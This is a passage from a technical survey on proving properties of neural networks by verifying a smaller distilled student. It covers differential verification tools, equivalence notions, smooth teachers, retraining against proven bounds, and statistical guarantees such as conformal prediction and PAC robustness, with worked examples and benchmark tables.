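- Student: max(0, 1.9x + 0.1), which ranges from 0 to 2.0

The two neurons' inputs differ by 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so their outputs also differ by at most 0.1. From the ranges alone, we could conclude only that the neurons differ by at most 2.1.

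At the next layer, the difference has two causes. If the neurons' outputs are a_t and a_s and the next weights are w_t and w_s, then

w_t·a_t − w_s·a_s = w_t(a_t − a_s) + (w_t − w_s)a_s

The first term carries the earlier difference forward, and the second comes from the change in weight. With weights of 1.5 and 1.4, the total is at most 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.35, which is the exact maximum. The ranges alone would give a bound of 1.5 × 2.1 = 3.15.

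VeryDiff, the tool from *Revisiting Differential Verification*, combines this idea with zonotopes. A zonotope describes a set as a centre plus a weighted sum of variables that each range from −1 to 1. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference, and splits the input region in half if the result is inconclusive. Teuber and colleagues compared it with other tools on pairs of ReLU networks, with a limit of two minutes per query:

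| Tool | Aircraft, ε = 0.05: proved, refuted | Digits, ε = 1: proved, refuted |
|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150, 153 | 352, 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121, 150 | 175, 110 |
| Marabou | 110, 109 | 10, 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37, 142 | 0, 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16, 3 | Not run in full |

VeryDiff gave the most proofs on both the 306 aircraft queries and the 701 digit queries. Most of its advantage on the digits came from tracking the difference between the two networks. With that feature turned off, it proved only 23 digit queries instead of 352. α,β-CROWN and Marabou analysed a joint network, where errors from over-approximating the two networks can add up instead of cancelling.

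These results don't carry over to most distilled students, because the second network in every pair was a pruned copy of the first. Pruning had removed 5% to 30% of the neurons in the table's aircraft pairs and 5% in the digit pairs. An extended version of the paper, by Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), also covers networks that were trained further after pruning. Tracking the difference still helped VeryDiff, but the speedup on a set of rice classifiers shrank as the two networks' weights became more different, and it was smaller with four hidden layers than with two.

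A student trained from random weights has no natural pairing between its neurons and the teacher's. This method can measure a large difference even between two networks that compute the same function. For example, if the student is an exact copy of the teacher with its hidden neurons in a different order, ε is 0, but neurons in the same position may have completely different weights. Reordering the neurons fixes the problem in this case, but a smaller student with its own weights may have no good pairing.

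VeryDiff also requires both networks to have the same number of layers. Its evaluation doesn't include independently structured pairs, so its performance on them is unknown. ReluDiff does not work on networks with different structures, according to the 2021 paper. Even when the structures matched, it was fast on a pair whose weights differed by about 0.0001 on average but timed out for tight values of ε on a retrained pair whose weights differed by about 0.5 on average.

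All these proofs also depend on the solver's arithmetic. According to the extended paper, current equivalence tools lack a principled argument that they remain sound under floating-point rounding.

### Equivalence where a network is confident

Even when ε is small, a student classifier can disagree with its teacher near the boundary between two classes, because any difference can change the student's choice where the teacher's two highest scores are tied. Two networks are therefore unlikely to be top-1 equivalent on a large region that contains such a boundary. This also explains why tracking differences did not help VeryDiff prove top-1 equivalence. On two sets of digit queries, tracking differences slightly reduced the number of proofs, from 1,433 to 1,401 and from 895 to 885.

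Teuber and colleagues propose a weaker property, δ-top-1 equivalence. It requires the two networks to choose the same class wherever the first one gives its chosen class a probability of at least δ, with 0.5 ≤ δ < 1.

The softmax function isn't linear, but a linear condition covers every case that matters. If class i has probability at least δ, any other class j has probability at most 1 − δ. The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(zᵢ − zⱼ), where z are the scores before softmax, so

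zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ))

For δ = 0.9, the score gap is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. The second network then chooses the same class if each of its scores is within 1.09 of the first network's, because two such differences add up to less than the gap. For δ = 0.99, each score can differ by up to about 2.3.

The condition is exact for two classes, but with more classes it also includes some inputs below the confidence threshold. With five classes, if the other four scores are all 2.2 below the highest, the top probability is only about 0.69. A proof over this larger set is still valid, but a counterexample may fall below the threshold and needs checking.

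Teuber and colleagues tested the property on small classifiers of particle jets, with 16 inputs, five classes and between 40 and 160 ReLUs. VeryDiff proved 77 of 1,600 queries, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN. In another 1,427 queries, it found an input where the first network met the confidence threshold but the second disagreed. Some of the pruned networks had lost much of their accuracy, so such disagreements were to be expected. In one of the better results, VeryDiff took 300 seconds to prove equivalence at δ = 0.9 for a network that had 40 ReLUs before pruning.

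Teuber and colleagues define δ-top-1 equivalence using the original network's confidence, because they trust the original and want to check its replacement. In distillation, a designer who wants proofs about the student to apply to the teacher should use the student's confidence instead. The exact verifier can prove that the student chooses a class with a sufficient score gap throughout a region, and δ-top-1 equivalence then guarantees that the teacher chooses the same class there.

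### When the teacher is smooth

Xiang and Shao's construction works for any activation function, so it can also combine a tanh teacher and a ReLU student into a joint network. But that network contains all the teacher's tanh units, so an exact verifier for ReLU networks cannot encode it. Bounding the difference therefore requires a verifier that can handle smooth units, which distillation was meant to make unnecessary. A designer who has such a verifier can also use it to verify the property on the teacher directly, which is a smaller problem than analysing both networks.

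One candidate is GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. It forms part of α,β-CROWN and supports functions such as tanh, sigmoid and GELU. To bound the joint network, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Find the range of inputs to each nonlinear unit and enclose the unit's curve between two straight lines over that range.
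2. Combine these lines through the layers to bound the difference between teacher and student.
3. If the bound is above the desired ε, choose a unit that contributes a lot to the looseness and split its input range.
4. Repeat the calculation for each part, and stop when every part is below ε.

Splitting a ReLU at zero removes its approximation error, because each part is a straight line. Splitting a tanh unit reduces the error but never to zero, because each part is still curved. For example, if the input ranges from 0 to 2, the closest pair of parallel lines enclosing the curve has a vertical gap of about 0.28. Splitting the range at 1 reduces the gap to about 0.08 on the left and 0.04 on the right.

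This kind of verifier can therefore approach the true maximum difference but may not reach it. If the true maximum is 0.10, the verifier can in principle prove a bound of 0.11 with enough splits, but it may never prove a bound of exactly 0.10. A slightly loose ε matters little if the student's margins are large.

An alternative is to enclose the teacher in a form that a MILP can represent. For inputs between −3 and 3, a piecewise-linear function with 19 pieces approximates tanh to within 0.01. The MILP can represent each tanh unit as this function plus an error variable between −0.01 and 0.01. Any bound it proves on the joint network then holds for the real teacher. But the same encoding, without the student, could verify the teacher directly.

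Using a student can still save time if one bound serves many proofs. Suppose that verifying one property takes time A on the teacher and B on the student, and that proving the bound takes time C. For N properties, the student is worthwhile if C + N·B is less than N·A, which means

N > C/(A − B)

In the cruise-control study, A − B was about 11.3 seconds. If the bound took an hour to prove, the method would save time after 320 verification runs of that kind. A designer might need that many to cover different starting speeds, road conditions or safety rules. Each run has 300 control steps, and a longer run would increase the saving without changing the time needed to prove the bound, as long as the states stay inside the region the bound covers.

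Distillation is much less worthwhile when the properties cover separate small regions. Verifying robustness around ten photographs, for example, requires either ten local bounds or one bound that covers all ten regions. Proving each local bound requires analyzing the whole teacher on the same region as the property, so verifying the teacher directly is likely to be easier. One bound over all possible images would avoid repeating the work, but would probably be very hard to prove and too large to be useful. A shared bound is most promising for controllers with few inputs, where many properties cover the same region.

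There seem to be very few published proofs that bound the difference between a smooth teacher and a ReLU student, even from 2025 and 2026. The 2025 work on the Lorenz attractor described earlier compares two networks with certified bounds, but both use ReLUs, and VeryDiff's method is also for ReLU networks. It is therefore unclear how small an ε current tools could prove for a smooth teacher of practical size, or how long the proof would take.

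### Retraining against the bound

If the proved ε is too large, the designer can use the verifier's result to improve the student. Chen, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*, do this in a loop:

1. Compute the largest difference between teacher and student over the region.
2. Find inputs where the difference exceeds a threshold, such as half the largest difference.
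3. Correct the training targets at those inputs and add them to the training data.
4. Distil again and recompute the largest difference, stopping once it is small enough.

They tested the loop on one randomly constructed ReLU teacher with two inputs, two outputs and three hidden layers of 20 units. The student had two hidden layers of five units. Over inputs between 0 and 0.5, retraining cut the bound by 36%, from 0.107 to 0.069. This lowered the student margin above which the teacher is guaranteed to give the same classification from 0.21 to 0.14. The result is encouraging but limited evidence, since it comes from a single small pair with no smooth units.

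Chen and colleagues also argue that distillation itself reduces the largest difference. They use the earlier result that, at high temperature, the distillation loss becomes a squared difference between the networks' scores. But training minimises the average loss over the data, and that average can fall while the largest difference rises. Suppose a student differs from its teacher by 0.05 at each of 100 inputs, so the mean squared error is 0.0025. If retraining reduces 99 of the errors to 0.01 and raises the last to 0.3, the mean squared error falls to about 0.001, but the largest error increases sixfold.

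The loop is still sound because it recomputes the bound after training, so the final bound is valid for the final student, whatever caused the improvement.

At least as printed, the correction in step 3 can move the student away from the teacher. The new target is the student's output plus a fraction β of the largest difference, so it is always higher than the student's output. Suppose the student outputs 0.5 where the teacher outputs 0.4. If the largest difference is 0.1 and β is 0.5, the target becomes 0.55, which is further from the teacher's output. Using the teacher's own output as the target avoids this and takes only one more query.

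*CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar loop for quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits. A genetic algorithm chooses how many bits each layer gets, and a verifier then checks equivalence by looking for inputs that the quantised network classifies differently from the original. If it finds one, the next search must choose bit widths that make the two networks agree on that input. The method accepts a network only when the verifier finds no counterexample. A designer could apply the same rule to distillation, although retraining a student does not guarantee that it will match the teacher on each new counterexample.

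### Deriving the smaller network from the teacher

Sound network reduction, as in Ladner and Althoff's method described earlier, builds the smaller network directly from the original. The error bounds are part of the construction, so there is no need to compare two finished networks.

The method groups neurons whose outputs all stay within δ of some value y over the input region, where δ is now a distance rather than a probability. For sigmoid units, 0 and 1 are natural choices of y because many units output values close to one of them. If a group's outputs lie in the intervals I and its outgoing weights are W, removing the group changes the next layer's bias from b to b + W·I.

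The method reduces each layer during verification, so it doesn't need to analyse the full network first. It works for sigmoid and tanh units as well as ReLUs.

The reduction gives the designer less freedom than distillation does, because the remaining units keep their activation functions. It also depends on finding neurons whose outputs barely vary over the region, which is easier when the region is small.

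A designer could combine the two methods by first reducing a sigmoid teacher, then putting the reduced version in the joint network with a ReLU student. At every input, the reduced network's possible outputs include the teacher's output, so a bound on their difference from the student's output would also hold for the teacher. The verifier would have fewer smooth units to split, but the added intervals would make ε larger.

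## Statistical bounds on the difference

Every method described so far for proving a discrepancy bound ε requires analysing the whole teacher, and some teachers are too large for that. A designer can instead run the teacher and student on the same inputs and measure the difference between their outputs. If the inputs are a random sample, the results can bound how often the difference exceeds ε, but they cannot prove that it never does.

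### How many samples are enough

Suppose a designer draws n inputs independently from one distribution, and the two networks differ by at most ε on all of them. If more than a fraction p of inputs had a larger difference, the chance of missing all of those inputs in n draws would be less than (1 − p)ⁿ. Requiring this chance to be at most δ gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

With that many samples, the designer can say with confidence 1 − δ that the difference exceeds ε on at most a fraction p of inputs. For p = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, n is 4,603. Cutting p to 0.0001 raises n tenfold, to 46,050, while cutting δ to 0.001 raises it only to 6,905. n doesn't depend on the size of the teacher or the number of its inputs.

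The designer doesn't have to choose ε in advance, because the rule also holds if ε is the largest difference in the sample. But the sample must play no part in training the student. If the designer retrains the student after seeing the result, they must draw another sample to test it.

A proof that the student's margin exceeds 2ε throughout a region transfers to the teacher at every input there except those where the networks differ by more than ε. These exceptions don't depend on the property being proved, so one sample can support any number of proofs, including later ones. The designer should draw the sample from the region itself. If the region contains only 1% of the sampled distribution, an overall exception rate of 0.1% could mean that the networks differ by more than ε on 10% of the region.

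Robustness doesn't transfer this way, because it depends on every input near a given one. Suppose the input ranges from 0 to 1, and the teacher matches the student except at 1,000 evenly spaced spikes, each a millionth wide. The spikes cover only 0.1% of the interval, but every input is within about 0.0005 of one. A student that is robust to changes of that size at every input could therefore agree with its teacher on 99.9% of inputs, even though the teacher isn't robust to them at any input.

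### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a sample of differences to bound the next one. The designer sorts k differences from smallest to largest and takes the one ranked

r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the next input comes independently from the same distribution, its difference is equally likely to fall in any of the k + 1 positions among the others. The chance that it is no larger than the r-th value is therefore at least r/(k + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

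For α = 0.05 and k = 99 differences, the rank is 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest difference. With 19 differences, the rank is 19, so the bound is the largest difference. With 18, the rank is still 19, which exceeds the number of differences, so there is no finite bound.

The 95% is an average over both possible samples and new inputs, so the bound from a particular sample can cover fewer than 95% of inputs. With k = 60, the rank is 58, and there is about a 42% chance that the true coverage is below 95%. Using the largest of the 60 differences reduces this chance to about 5%, in line with the sampling rule, but gives a looser bound.

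### Image-based controllers with small students

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, applied conformal prediction to controllers that read camera images. Their teachers were convolutional ReLU networks that took a 64 × 64 image and a velocity as input. The students read the physical state directly, such as an angle and its rate of change, so the verifier never had to handle an image. The method works as follows:

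1. Run the teacher from random starting states, record its states and actions, and train students on them, each for its own part of the starting set. The training reuses Fan and colleagues' two-objective method.
2. Compute reachable sets for each student.
3. Divide the starting set into small regions and run both controllers from 60 random states in each. Record the largest difference in each run and use conformal prediction with α = 0.05 to bound it.
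4. Enlarge the student's reachable sets by this bound and check whether the final set lies inside the goal.

If the bound is too large, the method splits the region and trains new students with a stricter error limit. If the reachable sets are too loose, it lowers the limit on the Lipschitz constant.

Each run counts as one sample because the states within a run depend on each other. The difference can be measured between the two systems' states at the same time, which gives a trajectory bound, or between their actions, which gives an action bound. A trajectory bound enlarges the reachable sets after they are computed, while an action bound widens the range of actions at every step, so its effect can build up over the run.

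The students have two layers of 20 units with sigmoid and tanh activations instead of ReLU. The verifier, POLAR, encloses the controller and the dynamics in polynomials with error intervals, so it over-approximates the reachable sets rather than computing them exactly. The statistical step would work the same way with a ReLU student.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum, a car that must climb a hill (the mountain car), and a pole balanced on a cart. They divided the starting states into small cells and called a cell safe if ten simulated runs from it all reached the goal. The table shows the share of safe cells that each method verified. The first column uses conformal prediction on the teacher's runs alone, and the others use four students, or ten for the mountain car. In the noise tests, the image showed a state slightly different from the true one.

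| System | No student | Trajectory bound: no noise, less, more | Action bound: no noise, less, more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4%, 67.3%, 52.7% | 40.5%, 36.8%, 19.2% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.1%, 68.0%, 41.9% | 26.6%, 15.6%, 6.6% |
| Cartpole | 67.0% | 74.5%, 71.1%, 62.5% | 72.4%, 67.2%, 60.4% |

Without noise, students with trajectory bounds clearly beat sampling the teacher alone. Action bounds did worse than sampling alone on two of the three systems, and with a single student they verified only 6.0% of the pendulum's safe cells. Noise reduced the number of cells verified, but the verdicts stayed about as reliable. For each method, at least 96% of verified cells were safe without noise, and at least 97% were safe in the noise tests.

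The benchmark for "safe" is based on sampled runs, so even if all ten runs from a cell succeed, we can only say with 95% confidence that at most 26% of its starting states fail.

### What the conformal bound covers

*Bridging Dimensions* states in its theorems that, with probability at least 1 − α, the enlarged sets contain every run the teacher can make from the starting set. Conformal prediction doesn't support a claim this strong. Its guarantee covers one new random run, and the proofs extend it to all runs without justifying the step. If the teacher strays far from the student on 4% of the starting states in a region, the bound can cover the other 96%, as conformal prediction requires, while the enlarged sets miss runs that start in the 4%.

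The exceptions can also cluster. Each pendulum region contains 625 of the cells that Geng and colleagues verified, so exceptions covering 5% of a region could fill 31 whole cells. The 95% therefore does not apply to the verdict on any particular cell.

Combining regions causes a similar problem. The pendulum has 64 regions. If each region's bound covers 95% of runs, the chance that 64 random runs, one from each region, all stay within their bounds is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. Raising this chance to 95% by dividing α among the regions would take at least 1,279 runs per region instead of 60.

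A narrower claim does hold for a new starting state drawn at random from the same distribution. The teacher's run from that state stays inside the enlarged sets with probability at least 95%. Like the main analysis by Geng and colleagues, this assumes that each state always produces the same image, which would not be true if the lighting changed. They acknowledge that sampling weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification, and suggest that comparing the networks with a solver might restore it.

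More recently, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) verifies the original image-based controller together with an artificial camera. This camera is a network trained to generate the image from the state, with extra weight on the pixels that affect the controller's action. On the cartpole, a better way of dividing the starting set cut the undecided share from 21.88% to 8.18%. These proofs hold for the artificial camera, so whether they apply to the real one again depends on how much the two differ.

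*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) also computes reachable sets for image-based controllers without a student. It handles color images of up to 100 × 100 pixels, though the sets become looser over longer runs. The controllers are six-layer fully connected networks, so the results don't show that the method works on a large convolutional teacher.

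### PAC guarantees for robustness

A guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, if it holds with a stated confidence for all but a small fraction of inputs. The sampling rule gives a PAC guarantee. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021) learns a simple model of a network from samples, with a PAC guarantee on the model's accuracy, and analyses the model instead of the network.

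*Distillation Based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees* (Indri, Blohm and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to distillation and to global robustness. A classifier is globally robust if no change below a chosen size alters its decision at any input where its confidence is high enough. The paper derives how many samples distillation needs so that proving the student globally robust gives a PAC guarantee for the teacher.

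Their training aligns the gradients of the two networks, which describe how each output changes with the input. If the outputs and gradients both match at a point, the networks also behave similarly very close to it. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) had proposed aligning gradients because standard distillation fails to preserve robustness.

The result depends on the assumption that a verifier can prove the student globally robust. A year later, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, wrote that such methods, including their own distillation method, work only for networks with hundreds of parameters. Their new method drops the student and samples the large network directly:

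1. Draw a large random sample of inputs.
2. At each input, record the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest input that it classifies differently. An adversarial attack or a verifier estimates this distance.
3. For any confidence threshold, take the smallest distance among the sampled inputs that reach it.

In one setting, the sample contained 989,534 images. This gives 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of the inputs that reach a threshold are less robust than the smallest distance in the sample would indicate. The guarantee holds simultaneously for every threshold that, according to the sample, at least 1% of inputs reach. The simple sampling rule needs only 46,050 images at the same underlying error rate of 0.0001, but it covers only one threshold and distance, fixed in advance.

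Blohm and colleagues tested networks with up to 9.5 million parameters on images of digits and everyday objects. In 211 of 230 trials, the results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee. They suggest that many of the other 19 trials failed because the sample, made by adding noise to a limited set of images, did not quite follow the true distribution. When an attack estimates the distances, the guarantee covers only the failures the attack can find.

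### When the distribution changes

Blohm and colleagues also calculate what happens if the sample comes from a slightly different distribution. Let Λ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. In the setting above, the limit on the share of less robust inputs becomes

(0.0001 + Λ) / (0.01 − Λ)

This is 1% with Λ = 0 and 12% with Λ = 0.001. With Λ = 0.005 it exceeds 100%, so it is useless.

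The simple sampling rule is less sensitive, because its limit rises only from p to p + Λ. Suppose a designer samples summer driving and finds that the difference exceeds ε on at most 0.1% of inputs. If 2% of the car's inputs in winter show snow and the rest are distributed as before, the limit rises to about 2.1%, because the networks might differ by more than ε on every snowy image and the summer sample would not reveal it.

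### Confidence preservation

*Confidence Preservation Property in Knowledge Distillation Abstractions* (Vengertsev and Sherman, 2024) tested whether a student is as confident as its teacher on the same inputs, where confidence is the probability a network gives to its chosen class. The teacher was BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, and the students were two versions of TinyBERT with 14.5 million and 67 million parameters.

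For each training input on which both networks choose the same class, they subtract the teacher's confidence from the student's. They say distillation preserves confidence if the root mean square of these differences is at most 0.05. Distillation met this limit on three of six language tasks. On the other three, they adjusted the training settings until the students met it, without losing accuracy.

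Comparing the two networks input by input revealed differences that did not appear in summary statistics. On the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the networks had a similar overall spread of confidence and similar calibration errors, but the difference measured input by input exceeded the limit.

This is a useful test of fidelity, but it gives no guarantee about new inputs because it uses the student's training data. Vengertsev and Sherman chose that data because this measure of confidence is unreliable far from it. The limit also permits large differences on a few inputs, such as 0.5 on 1% of the inputs compared. The difference is undefined where the networks choose different classes, which is where a proof about the student is most likely to mislead.

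### When inputs are not adversarial

A statistical bound offers little protection if someone can choose the inputs. If one input in a million makes the teacher fail, an attacker needs to find only that one. But many systems have no attacker. For example, nobody chooses the gusts of wind that a controller must handle. Blohm (2025) points out in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* that testing is usually the only alternative when a system and its surroundings are too complex for formal verification. A measured failure rate may then be enough, as it often is for mechanical parts.

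Whether a statistical bound is enough depends on how often the system runs and how much harm a failure causes. Suppose a robot repeats a task 1,000 times a day, and sampling shows that its teacher exceeds the allowed difference on at most 0.1% of runs. That still allows an average of one such run a day, though not all of them would necessarily cause harm. Lowering the limit to one run in a million, again with 99% confidence, requires about 4.6 million runs with no exceptions, which would take the robot more than 12 years. A simulator could be much faster, but the guarantee would then apply to the simulator's distribution of runs, which may differ from the robot's.
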